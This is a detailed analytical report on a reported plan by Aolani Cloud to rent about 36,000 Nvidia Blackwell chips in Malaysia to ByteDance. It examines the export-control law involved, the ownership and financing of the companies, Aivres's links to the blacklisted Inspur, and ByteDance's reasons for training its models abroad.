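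There is a serious argument that a licence was necessary anyway, based on the wording of the May 2026 guidance. The guidance opens by describing exports *to* companies with Chinese headquarters, but its detailed statement of the requirement covers items *for* them. If Aolani ordered 36,000 chips because ByteDance had agreed to use them all, then in ordinary English the chips were for ByteDance, whoever owned them. BIS may have some sympathy with this broad reading. Its November 2026 rule makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely, and Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable".

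But the same rule contains good evidence for the narrower reading. In it, BIS describes the headquarters test as existing law, and presents its control on remote access as a new measure and "a logical extension of existing controls". If the headquarters test had already covered chips bought to serve a Chinese tenant, much of the extension would have been unnecessary. The narrower reading also fits the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and is probably the better one. Still, an exporter that knew about the ByteDance contract was taking a legal risk that it would not have taken with an American tenant.

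The legal case for Aolani renting the chips to ByteDance rests mainly on the 2009 BIS opinion, which addressed a somewhat different arrangement. The company that requested the opinion had described a shared pool of machines, in which software assigns each job to whatever is free and nobody can tell which computer a customer is using. BIS warned that any deviation from the facts in the request might lead to different obligations. As the Journal described the Malaysian plan, ByteDance would have a cluster of about 500 systems to work with, which is closer to having dedicated machines than to sharing a pool.

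The terms of the contract could have turned the service into a sale, although the size of the order did not. It would be much easier to say that ByteDance had received the machines if its employees had physical control of the racks, or if the contract let it remove the machines or keep them at the end. The contract is not public, so the best available evidence is Aolani's own statement that its customers have no claim on the chips.

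Aolani also had some protection if an earlier link turned out to be unlawful. Under US rules, a company can commit a violation by knowingly using or servicing goods that were exported in breach of the controls. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS said that "bona fide operators" of data centres who otherwise complied with the regulations could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. Baker McKenzie reads this as apparent relief from that liability, and notes that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. The relief covered ongoing use but not new deliveries, so it would have helped Aolani more with racks already running than with any that Aivres had yet to ship.

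Under the rules in force in 2026, ByteDance could also bring a model it had trained on B200 chips in Malaysia into China without a licence, although the chips themselves needed one. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) of advanced models that their developers keep private, starting at 10²⁶ training operations. The full Malaysian cluster would pass that level in about a month at the rate of Nvidia's training test, or in about 11 weeks at Beam's. BIS never enforced the control on weights either, and removed it from the regulations in November 2026.

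## Aolani Cloud, the owner and operator

The Malaysian plan was legal only if Aolani really owned the chips and its ultimate parent was not Chinese. There is little public information about the parent. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's article, a group of investors set up Aolani in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. The summary names only one investor, the Singapore venture capital firm K3 Ventures, and doesn't give the size of its stake, so readers can't tell from it who controls Aolani.

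K3 also has ties to ByteDance. TVS Motor's *Kuok Meng Xiong*, an undated profile of K3's founder, lists ByteDance among the firm's 70 investments and Kuok as a director of ByteDance (Singapore). DealStreetAsia's *Kuok Meng Xiong*, also undated, lists Kuok as a board member of "ByteDance SEA", presumably its Southeast Asian business. These ties may help explain how a company little more than a year old came to lease servers to ByteDance, but neither profile mentions Aolani. The ties also don't make Aolani Chinese under the headquarters test, because K3's stake in ByteDance doesn't give ByteDance a stake in Aolani.

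Aolani's chief executive, Nicholas Chia, is a former banker. According to Singapore Technology Week's *Nicholas Chia*, Chia started at Citi, held senior posts at Standard Chartered, OCBC and CLSA, and then worked on data centre investments and projects at Verdnex Data Centers and Racks Central. Chia's duties at Aolani include raising money from institutions and installing GPU clusters.

Aolani seems to put its chips mostly in other companies' buildings. At its planned site in the Philippines, for example, a local partner supplies the data centre, and Aolani supplies and runs the computing equipment. This makes expansion cheaper, but Aolani still has to pay for the chips, which are the most expensive part.

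### Nvidia's partner programme

Aolani says it has been an Nvidia Cloud Partner since 2023, so it joined within a few months of its founding. It is a tier-1 partner, a status that Tom's Hardware says brings certification from Nvidia and priority access to its newest chips. The status does not replace an export licence, and every shipment still has to comply with BIS rules.

Nvidia says its field operations, finance and compliance teams review cloud partners, even those that buy from a server maker, as Aolani planned to do with Aivres. Nvidia did not describe what the teams check, but presumably the finance team checks whether the partner can pay, and the compliance team checks who owns it and where the hardware will go. Nvidia's statement to Tom's Hardware covers approval before delivery and does not mention any later checks on the partner's customers.

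By the time of the Journal's story, Aolani had reportedly been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance for about 13 months. Tom's Hardware thought it highly likely that leasing to ByteDance was Aolani's main business and that the H100 cluster was a trial run. Both are guesses, but the lease must have been small compared with the new plan, because all of Aolani's hardware was worth about $100 million in March 2026, enough to buy 20 of the 500 Blackwell racks at the reported price.

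Aolani has since looked for other business. In August it launched a service that lets customers run AI models and pay by the token instead of renting whole chips. In September Aolani (2026) announced that it would supply computing power to FriendliAI, a San Francisco company that runs AI models for other businesses. It did not say how many chips FriendliAI would use.

### Paying for $2.5 billion of servers

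A company with $100 million of hardware could hardly pay for a $2.5 billion order from its own income, or borrow that much against what it already owned. The money would have to come from new investors, ByteDance, lenders or suppliers. Nobody has said publicly which of them paid.

Margulies (2026) writes in *Asia's AI hardware bet has a financing problem* that Asia can build AI data centres but finds it harder to pay for the GPUs inside them. Nikkei Asia's *Asia's AI data center financing gets complicated* reports that data centre companies around Johor are also turning to potentially riskier funding beyond shareholders' money and ordinary loans.

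ByteDance could prepay part of its rent before the servers arrived. Aolani would use the money as a deposit on the hardware and deduct it from ByteDance's later bills. The Journal's report of initial payments fits this arrangement, but Tom's Hardware's account does not say who paid whom. The payments could just as well have been Aolani's deposit with Aivres.

The more ByteDance paid in advance, the more it would want a right to the machines if Aolani went bankrupt. But that right would weaken the legal case for treating the deal as a rental.

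Lenders were already accepting AI chips as collateral when the H100 was Nvidia's most advanced product. The Information reported at the time that Crusoe Energy, a former cryptocurrency miner, had borrowed $200 million, mainly to buy H100s, with the chips as security. If a borrower defaults, the lender can seize the chips and sell them. But the chips lose value as newer models come out. A lender that seized Aolani's B200s also could not have sold them to ByteDance or any other Chinese company without a licence.

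A lender to a cloud company may care more about the rent customers pay for the chips than about the chips' resale value. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer owes the rent whether or not it uses the chips, and the cloud company can pledge that income as security for a loan.

Suppose, for illustration, that ByteDance prepaid $500 million and Aolani borrowed the other $2 billion for four years at 10% interest. Equal yearly repayments would come to about $630 million, or $2.00 per hour for each of the 36,000 chips. SemiAnalysis's estimated retail price of $4.00 an hour would leave enough to pay for power, space and staff. A long contract with a customer as large as ByteDance could therefore support the debt, provided the rental stayed legal for four years. In March 2026 a lender had good reason to doubt that it would stay legal, because the House had voted in January to let BIS control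 remote access.

Banks did lend on this scale in the region later that year. Zankore, a new company, obtained a $3.1 billion loan from banks including Citi, ING and UOB to build a GPU cloud in Indonesia with Nvidia (Tjaardstra, 2026). The lenders' law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), worked on the security for the loan, the GPU contracts and export control questions.

In an earlier case, the Chinese data centre company Zdata, whose clients include ByteDance, was seeking about $500 million of private debt in September 2025 for a project in Johor, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese Data Center Firm Zdata Seeks $500 Million Private Loan* (2025). Aolani needed about five times as much. These cases make a loan to Aolani plausible, but there is no public record of one for the ByteDance order.

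Aivres may have given Aolani supplier credit, either by letting it pay later or by guaranteeing its debt to a bank, though nobody has reported this. Nvidia announced its own support programme in July 2026, too late to explain payments reportedly made by March.

### The September 2026 agreement with Nvidia

Under Nvidia's programme, a cloud company buys Nvidia's chips and rents out computing time on them. Nvidia receives its normal revenue from the sale and then a share of the rental income (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later*). In exchange for that share, Nvidia provides financial guarantees that help smaller cloud companies borrow, according to Chen (2026) in *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers*.

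Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* reports that the guarantees commit Nvidia to renting capacity in new data centres and to a minimum revenue. A bank then has less reason to worry about whether the cloud company can find customers, because Nvidia takes on part of that risk. Nvidia has done this on a very large scale, and The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* likens its role to that of a central bank for the companies expanding the market for its chips.

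When Nvidia introduced the programme, it said that even long-term commitments had not been enough for emerging AI companies to get financing. That casts some doubt on whether Aolani could have borrowed $2.5 billion on a rental contract alone. But Nvidia was describing young companies, and banks value a promise to pay from ByteDance far more than one from a startup.

The 22,000 Blackwell Ultra chips that Aolani announced on 21 September 2026 are covered by an agreement of this kind, which includes revenue sharing and credit support. Aolani said the agreement would give it access to financing. At the $69,000 per chip implied by the Journal's figures, the hardware would cost about $1.5 billion, and probably more because Blackwell Ultra is the newer model.

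YCO Cloud (2026), Aolani's partner in the Philippines, said a week later that the site there would start with more than 10,000 of these chips. That leaves fewer than 12,000 for Malaysia. YCO provides the data centre and local expertise, and Aolani's contribution includes GPU financing. Nvidia's support may therefore also be paying for part of the Philippine project, although neither company has published the terms.

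Nvidia may also want a say in who uses the chips. In August the Journal reported that Nvidia had told some cloud companies in the programme to rent only to customers it approved. It also reported that Nvidia had paused some deals after partners objected and its own staff raised antitrust concerns. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the programme was still in place and evolving, which does not address the reported restriction on customers.

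In November the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia was telling data centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). If that limit applies to Aolani and Nvidia measures it by number of chips, Chinese customers could use at most about 23,500 of Aolani's 48,000. ByteDance's reported 36,000 would exceed that.

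### The October 2026 letters of intent

A month after the Nvidia agreement, Aolani announced letters of intent to take up another 500 MW of data centre capacity in Malaysia. The sites would start operating in the second half of 2027 and bring Aolani's planned capacity there to up to 580 MW, Xinhua reported. Aolani would supply and run the GPUs.

Five hundred megawatts would power roughly 190,000 to 270,000 Blackwell chips, depending on whether the figure includes cooling. At the Journal's price per chip, they would cost $13 billion to $18 billion. Letters of intent are usually not binding, and these concern data centre space, so Aolani would still have to find the money for the chips. Aolani said the capacity would serve "global hyperscalers" (very large cloud and internet companies), AI companies and local demand. ByteDance could be one of the hyperscalers, but Aolani did not name any.

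### Whether the March order fits Aolani's figures

Aolani's total is about 26,000 chips, excluding the 22,000 in the Nvidia agreement. It could have owned at most about 5,000 of them in March, because $100 million would buy no more than that even at $20,000 apiece, a low price for an H100 and its share of a server. So Aolani must have installed or arranged to install at least 21,000 of the 26,000 between March and September.

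Those 21,000 chips would fill about 290 NVL72 racks and cost about $1.5 billion at the Journal's price. This is the best indirect evidence that a very large order went ahead, though it does not identify the customer. Aolani was also working with NVL72 racks by July, but at least some of them may not have been for ByteDance. The Rafay software for those racks is partly meant to let several customers share the equipment, according to *Aolani & Rafay deploy NVIDIA DSX OS on GB200 NVL72* (Mitchell, 2026).

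Aolani's power figures also suggest fewer than 36,000 chips for ByteDance. Aolani's total capacity, including the Philippines, was a little over 100 MW, and the Philippine site would need about 20 MW of that, so the roughly 80 MW in Malaysia probably has to supply both the new Blackwell Ultra chips there and ByteDance's racks. At 1.87 kilowatts per chip, 80 MW is enough for about 43,000 chips. If nearly 12,000 of those are the new chips, that leaves power for about 31,000 others, including ByteDance's, and fewer if the 80 MW also has to power the cooling.

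This calculation would be wrong if ByteDance had arranged the data centre space itself, because Aolani might then leave that space out of its figures. Better power management could also make room for more chips. In October Aolani (2026) announced a trial of technology from the American company Karman, which said its first commercial installation had gained 33% more computing capacity from the same power supply. Aolani had not yet shown a similar gain on its own racks.

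There are several possible explanations for the gap between 36,000 and 26,000, all of them inferences:

| Possible explanation | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Aolani ordered fewer chips than planned | Its chip total and its power capacity both point to a smaller number | Nobody has reported a reduction |
| Aolani is installing the order in stages and left the later ones out of its total | In March the project had reportedly reached only the first payments | The total does include other chips due in 2027 |
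| A separate company owns ByteDance's chips, so Aolani did not count them | Borrowers often put expensive equipment into a separate company for a loan | Aolani would then need other customers for more than 20,000 additional chips |
| The Journal's sources overstated the order | They were unnamed, and their figures were round | The number of systems, number of chips and price are consistent with one another |
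| The ByteDance deal fell through and other customers took the chips | Aolani has announced other business | No other customer of that size is publicly known |

The most likely explanation is a smaller order or one in stages, because either would account for the large increase since March and the shortfall from 36,000. If all 26,000 remaining chips were B200s for ByteDance, the cluster would have about 360 racks, or 72% of the reported number. The actual share is probably lower, since the 26,000 also include the older H100s and any chips Aolani rents to other customers.

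No public source confirms that Aolani has delivered any of the cluster to ByteDance. Neither company has announced a delivery, and Aolani does not mention ByteDance in its statements about its growth.

In late November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the US tightened its export controls (Liew, 2026, *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI server shipments to Malaysia*). The halt would affect Aolani's Malaysian deliveries for early 2027 and any of ByteDance's racks that had not yet arrived. The Philippines is not on the reported list.

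## Aivres and Inspur, the source of the servers

Aolani planned to buy its servers from Aivres, a server maker based in California, rather than directly from Nvidia. Nvidia designs the chips and the basic layout of the NVL72 rack, and companies such as Aivres build them into systems ready for use in a data centre.

A server maker typically buys the chips already mounted on boards, then adds storage, network cards, power supplies and cooling. For an NVL72 rack, it installs the compute and switch trays in a cabinet and connects them with cables. It then tests the rack under load, delivers it and replaces parts that fail under warranty.

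Aivres would also be the exporter, because the chips would leave the United States inside its servers. It would have to work out whether the shipment needed a licence, and check who Aolani was and what it wanted the servers for. Aivres, which has a blacklisted Chinese shareholder, would therefore be responsible for checking a sale that ultimately served a Chinese customer.

### From Inspur to Aivres

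Inspur began as a state-owned electronics factory, and its transistors went into China's first satellite in 1970, according to Air Freight News' *In blacklisting Inspur, US targets partner used by Intel and IBM*. By 2023 it was the world's third-largest server maker, with about 10% of the market. It did not develop its own processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Govt Blacklists Chinese Tech Firms Loongson and Inspur*, and relied on companies such as Intel and Nvidia for them.

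The US government took three measures against Inspur between 2020 and 2023. In 2020 the Defense Department put the company on a list of firms it said had links to the Chinese military. Intel briefly stopped selling chips to Inspur, then resumed because the list carried no sanctions. A year later President Biden banned Americans from investing in the company. The most serious measure came in March 2023, when BIS put Inspur Group on the Entity List. Data Center Dynamics' *US government blacklists China's largest server maker Inspur* describes all three.

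Inspur's California business soon became Aivres Systems. Asia Times traced the change through filings by Inspur Electronic Information Industry, the group's Shenzhen-listed company. An earlier filing called its American distribution business Inspur Systems. The August 2023 interim report called it Aivres Systems and still described it as wholly owned. The annual report published in April 2024 did not mention Aivres or any American operations.

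Little else seems to have changed at first. Free Press Journal's *Inspur Group Allegedly Bypassed US AI Chip Curbs* reports that *The New York Times* found the business kept the same offices and staff.

Aivres's current ownership is less clear. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Inspur held a 33% stake. Asia Times repeats that figure but also calls Aivres a subsidiary, which normally means the parent company controls it. It quotes a financial columnist who describes Aivres as a sister company of the Shenzhen-listed business, which would put both in the same group. A one-third shareholder can control a company if the other owners hold small stakes or vote with it, but the coverage doesn't identify them.

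Some Chinese commentators say that China Greatwall Technology Group, a company owned by China's central government, now fully controls Aivres. They cite no official announcement. If they are right, Aivres is still Chinese-owned but may no longer belong to Inspur.

### Why Aivres could go on buying

An Entity List entry covers the company that BIS names, but doesn't automatically cover its subsidiaries or other affiliates. According to Al Jazeera's *US tech firms grapple with latest curbs on China's Inspur*, as soon as BIS listed Inspur, suppliers were trying to work out whether they also had to stop supplying its Shenzhen-listed subsidiary, which BIS had not named but which shared its parent's corporate address.

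The Commerce Department told them that shipments to related companies were a "red flag", because the goods might end up with the parent. An exporter has to investigate a red flag before shipping. This did not ban sales to unlisted subsidiaries, but a supplier that ignored the risk could break the law if the goods ended up with the listed parent.

Aivres had another advantage over Inspur's Chinese subsidiaries, because Nvidia could deliver to it in California without an export licence. But Aivres could not legally buy restricted technology for Inspur. Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* notes that US law also bars companies from obtaining such technology on behalf of a blacklisted company. It is hard to tell when an affiliate is acting for its parent. Aivres kept the same offices and staff, which suggests that the business carried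 on much as before but doesn't show that Inspur received any servers. As a shareholder, Inspur could also profit from Aivres's sales without receiving any chips, since the Entity List restricts the supply of goods and technology rather than the payment of dividends.

BIS acted against the group again in March 2025, listing six Inspur subsidiaries, five in China and one in Taiwan. Fidelity reports that the department accused them of contributing to supercomputers for the Chinese military. Aivres was not among the six, although by then it had been exporting servers to Southeast Asia for nearly a year.

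### The 50% affiliates rule

In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which would have closed much of this gap. The rule automatically extends the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company in which it owns at least 50%, directly or through other companies. If several listed companies own stakes in the same company, those stakes are added together. Exporters would have to check who owned a customer as well as whether the customer itself was listed.

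The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. Shortly before that year was up, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). The notice gives no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. The ownership test is therefore not in force in early December 2026.

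A one-third stake would not be enough to bring Aivres under the rule even if BIS let it take effect again in January. Other listed companies would have to own at least another 17% of Aivres. The result changes if one of the other accounts of its ownership is correct:

| Ownership of Aivres | Who reports it | Would it meet the 50% test? |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned by Inspur's Shenzhen-listed company | The company's own interim report of August 2023 | Yes, if that company is on the list or listed companies own at least half of it |
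| Inspur owns 33% | *The Wall Street Journal*, November 2025 | No, unless other listed companies own at least 17% |
| China Greatwall has full control | Chinese commentators, without an official source | Not through China Greatwall, which is not on the Entity List |

It is tempting to suppose that Inspur cut its stake to get below 50%. But the date of the reduction isn't public, and it could have happened at any time between mid-2023 and November 2025. If Inspur had already sold most of its shares before September 2025, the sale was not a response to the published rule. (It might still have been a precaution. In December 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had urged BIS to trace the ownership of sanctioned companies.)

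The rule might not cover Aivres, an American company, even if Inspur owned all of it. Asia Times describes the test as applying to foreign companies, and the 2018 law behind the Entity List authorises a list of foreign persons. This may also be why BIS named a subsidiary in Taiwan in 2025 but not the business in California, although BIS has not said so. BIS can still tell an American exporter that particular shipments need a licence, or bar it from exporting if it has broken the rules.

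### The Indonesian racks

The earliest well-documented case of Aivres supplying servers for a cluster rented by a Chinese company is in Indonesia. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Aivres had sold 32 Nvidia GB200 racks to Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. The racks reportedly held about 2,300 chips in total, or 72 each. Indosat owned the racks, which were in Jakarta, and the Shanghai startup INF Tech used them remotely.

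This is the same chain as in the Malaysian plan, with Indosat in Aolani's place and INF Tech in ByteDance's. The main difference is size. Aolani's 500 racks would be nearly 16 times as many as Indosat's. Indosat also had an established telecommunications business, whereas Aolani was a young company.

The Malaysian figures look high next to Indosat's price. Indosat paid about $3.1 million per rack, or $43,000 per chip, compared with $5 million and $69,000 in the Journal's figures for Malaysia. At Indosat's price, 500 racks would cost about $1.6 billion, some $900 million less than the reported $2.5 billion. Prices may have risen between the two deals, or the Malaysian figure may include networking, storage and installation that Indosat paid for separately. The Journal's unnamed sources may also have overestimated the cost. Indosat's price is still a better comparison than an estimate for a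 whole data centre, because it comes from the same seller and is probably for the same kind of rack.

Asia Times describes the Journal's report differently, saying that some Aivres servers reached Southeast Asia and then went into China. It probably mistook remote use by a Chinese company for a shipment to China. The lawyers in Tom's Hardware's account could hardly have called the arrangement legal if the racks had gone to Shanghai without a licence. The same confusion became much more common after the next investigation.

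### The New York Times investigation

In September 2026 *The New York Times* published a much broader investigation of Aivres. Its reporters examined corporate documents, supply contracts and thousands of shipping records, and visited sites in China, Southeast Asia and California. They interviewed more than a dozen current and former officials, technology executives and analysts, according to Asia Times. The trade data company ImportGenius helped analyse the shipments.

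The newspaper found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the prices per chip in the Malaysian and Indonesian deals, $3 billion would buy roughly 43,000 to 69,000 Blackwell chips. The actual number could fall outside that range because the exports may have included several kinds of server at different prices.

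The reporters linked the machines to Chinese customers through the companies and data centres that received them, some of which provided cloud computing to businesses such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Shipping records are good evidence of what crossed a border and who received it, but they do not show who later logged in to the machines. That part of the finding has to rest on other evidence, such as contracts, corporate documents and interviews.

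Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) names Aolani and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, as recipients in Malaysia. This adds support for the link between Aivres and Aolani beyond the unnamed sources in the Journal's March story. Aolani said in March that it operated about $100 million of hardware, or about 3% of Aivres's $3 billion of Blackwell exports up to February. Most of those exports probably went to other companies, though Aolani may instead have received far more equipment than it was operating. If most did go to other companies, the 500 racks would be almost entirely in addition to the $3 billion and would nearly double it.

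### Whether the servers went to China

Several outlets reported that Aivres's exports had ended up in China. The Free Press Journal ran a story from the Indian news agency IANS under a headline about $5.6 billion of technology going to China. According to the story, the Blackwell servers went to Southeast Asia and then to China. Eastern Mirror ran much the same account.

AInauten's *How a Blacklisted Chinese Tech Giant Kept Buying America's Best A.I. Chips* reproduces *The New York Times*' summary, which says only that Aivres kept shipping chips "to feed China's leading A.I. firms". That could include chips in Malaysia, which Chinese firms can use over a network.

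The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) gave a more detailed account in *美國禁令爆大漏洞！中企「換招牌、繞道」拿到輝達AI晶片* (2026), which describes two separate supply chains. In one, Aivres exported equipment to data centres and technology companies in Southeast Asia, some of which served Chinese customers remotely. In the other, the Chinese company Maginfra imported servers from Malaysia into China.

Maginfra imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. More than 1,500 of them had prices consistent with high-end AI equipment. On paper, Maginfra has no direct connection to Inspur, but it has a state-owned background and an address near Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors on its patents had worked for Inspur. In November 2025, Maginfra signed a $165 million contract to sell high-performance computing technology to part of a Chinese state-owned bank.

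The reporters found that Chinese universities, including some that do defence research, had sought or obtained Maginfra and Inspur servers containing advanced chips. William George, head of research at ImportGenius, told the newspaper that it was hard not to see signs of a state-backed network for evading export controls.

The Maginfra findings are serious evidence that advanced servers entered China, but weaker evidence about Aivres. A high price can suggest that a server contains advanced chips, but it does not identify the model, and the connections between Maginfra and Inspur are circumstantial. The Liberty Times does not report that Maginfra's servers came from Aivres. IANS seems to have combined the two supply chains and applied the result to all of Aivres's exports. The difference matters legally because moving a server to China required a licence, while renting out time on it in Malaysia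 generally did not.

### Chinese-owned buyers in California

Aivres is one of at least two California companies with Chinese ownership and access to Nvidia's best chips. On 25 November 2026 CBS News published *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, an investigation into Aivres and a newer company, RiCloud AI. CBS had asked C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates sanctions violations, to carry out the analysis, according to *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026).

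RiCloud AI is a data centre company in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and based in Shenzhen. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later became a preferred partner (Faisal, 2026, *CBS Investigation*). Yuxing's chief executive has a degree in national defence mobilisation from a university run by the Chinese military. The degree is a reason for Nvidia to look more closely at the company, but it is weak evidence of what RiCloud does with its chips.

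In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. The deal was worth $120 million, nearly 200 times the $609,000 profit that Deutscher says the importer made the year before. If each server holds eight chips, as is common, the lease covers 2,400 chips, slightly more than INF Tech used in Jakarta.

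A buyer whose usual business is unrelated to the product is a familiar warning sign in export controls. There may be an innocent explanation, since companies do move into AI from other industries, but a supplier would want to know how the importer expected to pay and who would use the servers.

Like Aivres, RiCloud can take delivery of chips in California without an export licence, even though its parent is in China. Faisal reports that Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as domestic US sales in its public filings. The nearly $20 billion of sales to China that Nvidia reported for the previous year would therefore not include chips sold this way to Chinese-owned companies.

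CBS also examined Topmost, a company reportedly linked to a California businessman under indictment on charges of smuggling GPUs to China. Topmost's website calls it an authorised reseller for 2CRSi, a server maker that uses Nvidia's chips. 2CRSi disclosed in October 2026 that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a client, and said it had reported the client to the authorities itself. These allegations do not involve Aivres, and they concern smuggling rather than a lawful purchase by a company with a Chinese parent.

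CBS found that Nvidia lists Aivres as an "elite" partner, the highest tier of its partner programme. CBS took its figures for Aivres's exports from *The New York Times*, so it does not independently confirm them. It also calls Aivres Chinese-owned, which is hard to reconcile with Inspur's 33% stake unless Inspur has bought more shares or other Chinese investors hold much of the rest.

### Company replies and federal inquiries

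Aivres, Inspur, Maginfra, Alibaba and ByteDance did not answer questions from *The New York Times*. In 2023, Inspur said it was evaluating its addition to the Entity List but offered no further comment.

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the newspaper that Nvidia does not support diversion of its products. He said the company sells to well-known partners and works with them to make sure all sales comply with US export controls. His reply does not address the main finding about Aivres, which concerns remote use by Chinese companies rather than diversion.

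Nvidia has continued to work with Aivres. In May 2026, two months after the Journal reported on the Malaysian plan, Nvidia named Aivres among more than 20 companies starting full production of servers for its next generation of AI technology. Aivres also sells AI servers with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. AMD declined to comment to *The New York Times*.

The columnist quoted by Asia Times, who writes for the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, thought sanctions on Aivres would disrupt deliveries to data centres that serve ByteDance and Alibaba in Southeast Asia. The columnist did not say how quickly other server makers could replace Aivres.

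Federal officials had begun looking into Aivres's business by September 2026, according to the Liberty Times, but it was unclear how far they had got. In late November the US government had not accused Aivres or RiCloud of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026). That same week BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips. Aivres is not among the seven companies named in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

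Even without a listing, Aivres can no longer supply Aolani as freely as it could in March. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient qualifies for an exemption for companies with US headquarters. Aolani is headquartered in Singapore, so it would qualify only if its ultimate parent were American.

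## Why ByteDance rents computing power abroad, and where else it does so

ByteDance can pay for far more advanced chips than it can get in China. US rules stop it from buying Nvidia's best chips, and Chinese regulators have discouraged it from using the weaker ones the US allows. Renting abroad avoids both obstacles, because the chips belong to another company and never enter China.

### Demand and spending

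ByteDance's best-known AI product is Doubao, a chatbot with 345 million monthly users. Everlyn and colleagues call it China's ChatGPT and consider Seedance, ByteDance's video generator, the most advanced model of its kind. Generating a short video takes much more computing than generating a page of text, so Seedance could need a lot of chips even with far fewer users than Doubao.

ByteDance's older businesses also need chips. TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, use recommendation systems that predict what each person will want to watch and update those predictions as the person scrolls. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, sells computing power and AI models to other companies. In December 2025 the *South China Morning Post* linked demand from these businesses and from ByteDance's language models to a plan to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, about $2 billion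 more than the year before. The plan depended on Nvidia being free to sell the chips in China, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026).

Reported figures for ByteDance's total investment plans rose quickly during 2026. A preliminary plan from late 2025 had set aside 160 billion yuan for AI. By May the figure was more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion, partly because memory chips had become more expensive, according to two people cited in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). In September Bloomberg's sources said ByteDance was discussing spending up to $70 billion for the year, more than twice its 2025 total. Spending could reach $100 billion in 2027, according to *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026). All of these figures come from unnamed people, and the later ones may cover more types of spending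 than the earlier ones.

ByteDance could not fund $70 billion of investment from profits alone. Its net profit for the first half of 2026 fell slightly to $20 billion because of AI spending, although revenue grew by about 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. But it can borrow easily. In June it was discussing a loan of about $20 billion with banks, according to 丁. The banks offered more than $30 billion, and ByteDance had secured $29.6 billion by early September, according to Dina (2026), *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*.

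The Malaysian cluster is a small expense next to these sums. Renting 36,000 chips for a year at SemiAnalysis's estimated retail price would cost $1.26 billion, less than 2% of $70 billion.

### Restrictions from both governments

The Chinese restrictions began to affect ByteDance in the summer of 2025, soon after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia resume selling some AI chips in China. Three people told The Information that China's internet regulator, citing data security, had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips. In November 2025, The Information reported that regulators had stopped ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres.

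Beijing was also slow to accept the H200, the chip the US government agreed in January 2026 to consider for sale to China. Feng reports that four months later, Chinese companies still did not have Beijing's permission to import it. Meanwhile, ByteDance was spending a larger share of its budget on Chinese chips. Feng says this is common among Chinese technology companies, which want to reduce political risk and follow Beijing's call to buy domestic chips.

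These policies leave ByteDance with plenty of data centre space in China but too few of the best chips to fill it. Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in less than a year, according to Everlyn and colleagues, with few of the power and labour shortages that slow construction elsewhere. ByteDance already rents nearly all of the data centre capacity it uses in China, but there it typically rents only the building, whereas in Malaysia it would also rent the chips.

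### Training abroad and inference at home

Chinese companies are usually said to have adapted by training models on Nvidia chips abroad and running the finished models on Chinese chips at home. This makes technical sense because training depends more on mature software and fast links between chips, while a company can make up for weaker chips in inference by using more of them.

A finished model is also easy to move. DeepSeek-V3, for example, takes up about 685 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry it from Malaysia to China in about nine minutes. ByteDance could then install copies of its own model wherever it had chips to run them.

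The most direct evidence that ByteDance works this way is a *Financial Times* report from November 2025, whose sources said that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres. ByteDance's growing budget for Chinese chips is consistent with the other half of the account, but Feng does not say what those chips would be used for.

The evidence is clearer for Tencent, which has leased about 100,000 advanced chips in South-East Asia from the American company Oracle. Tencent's executives said new computing capacity would go first to training larger versions of Hunyuan, its family of AI models, and then to running them, according to *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026). Tencent might later rent some of the capacity to its own cloud customers.

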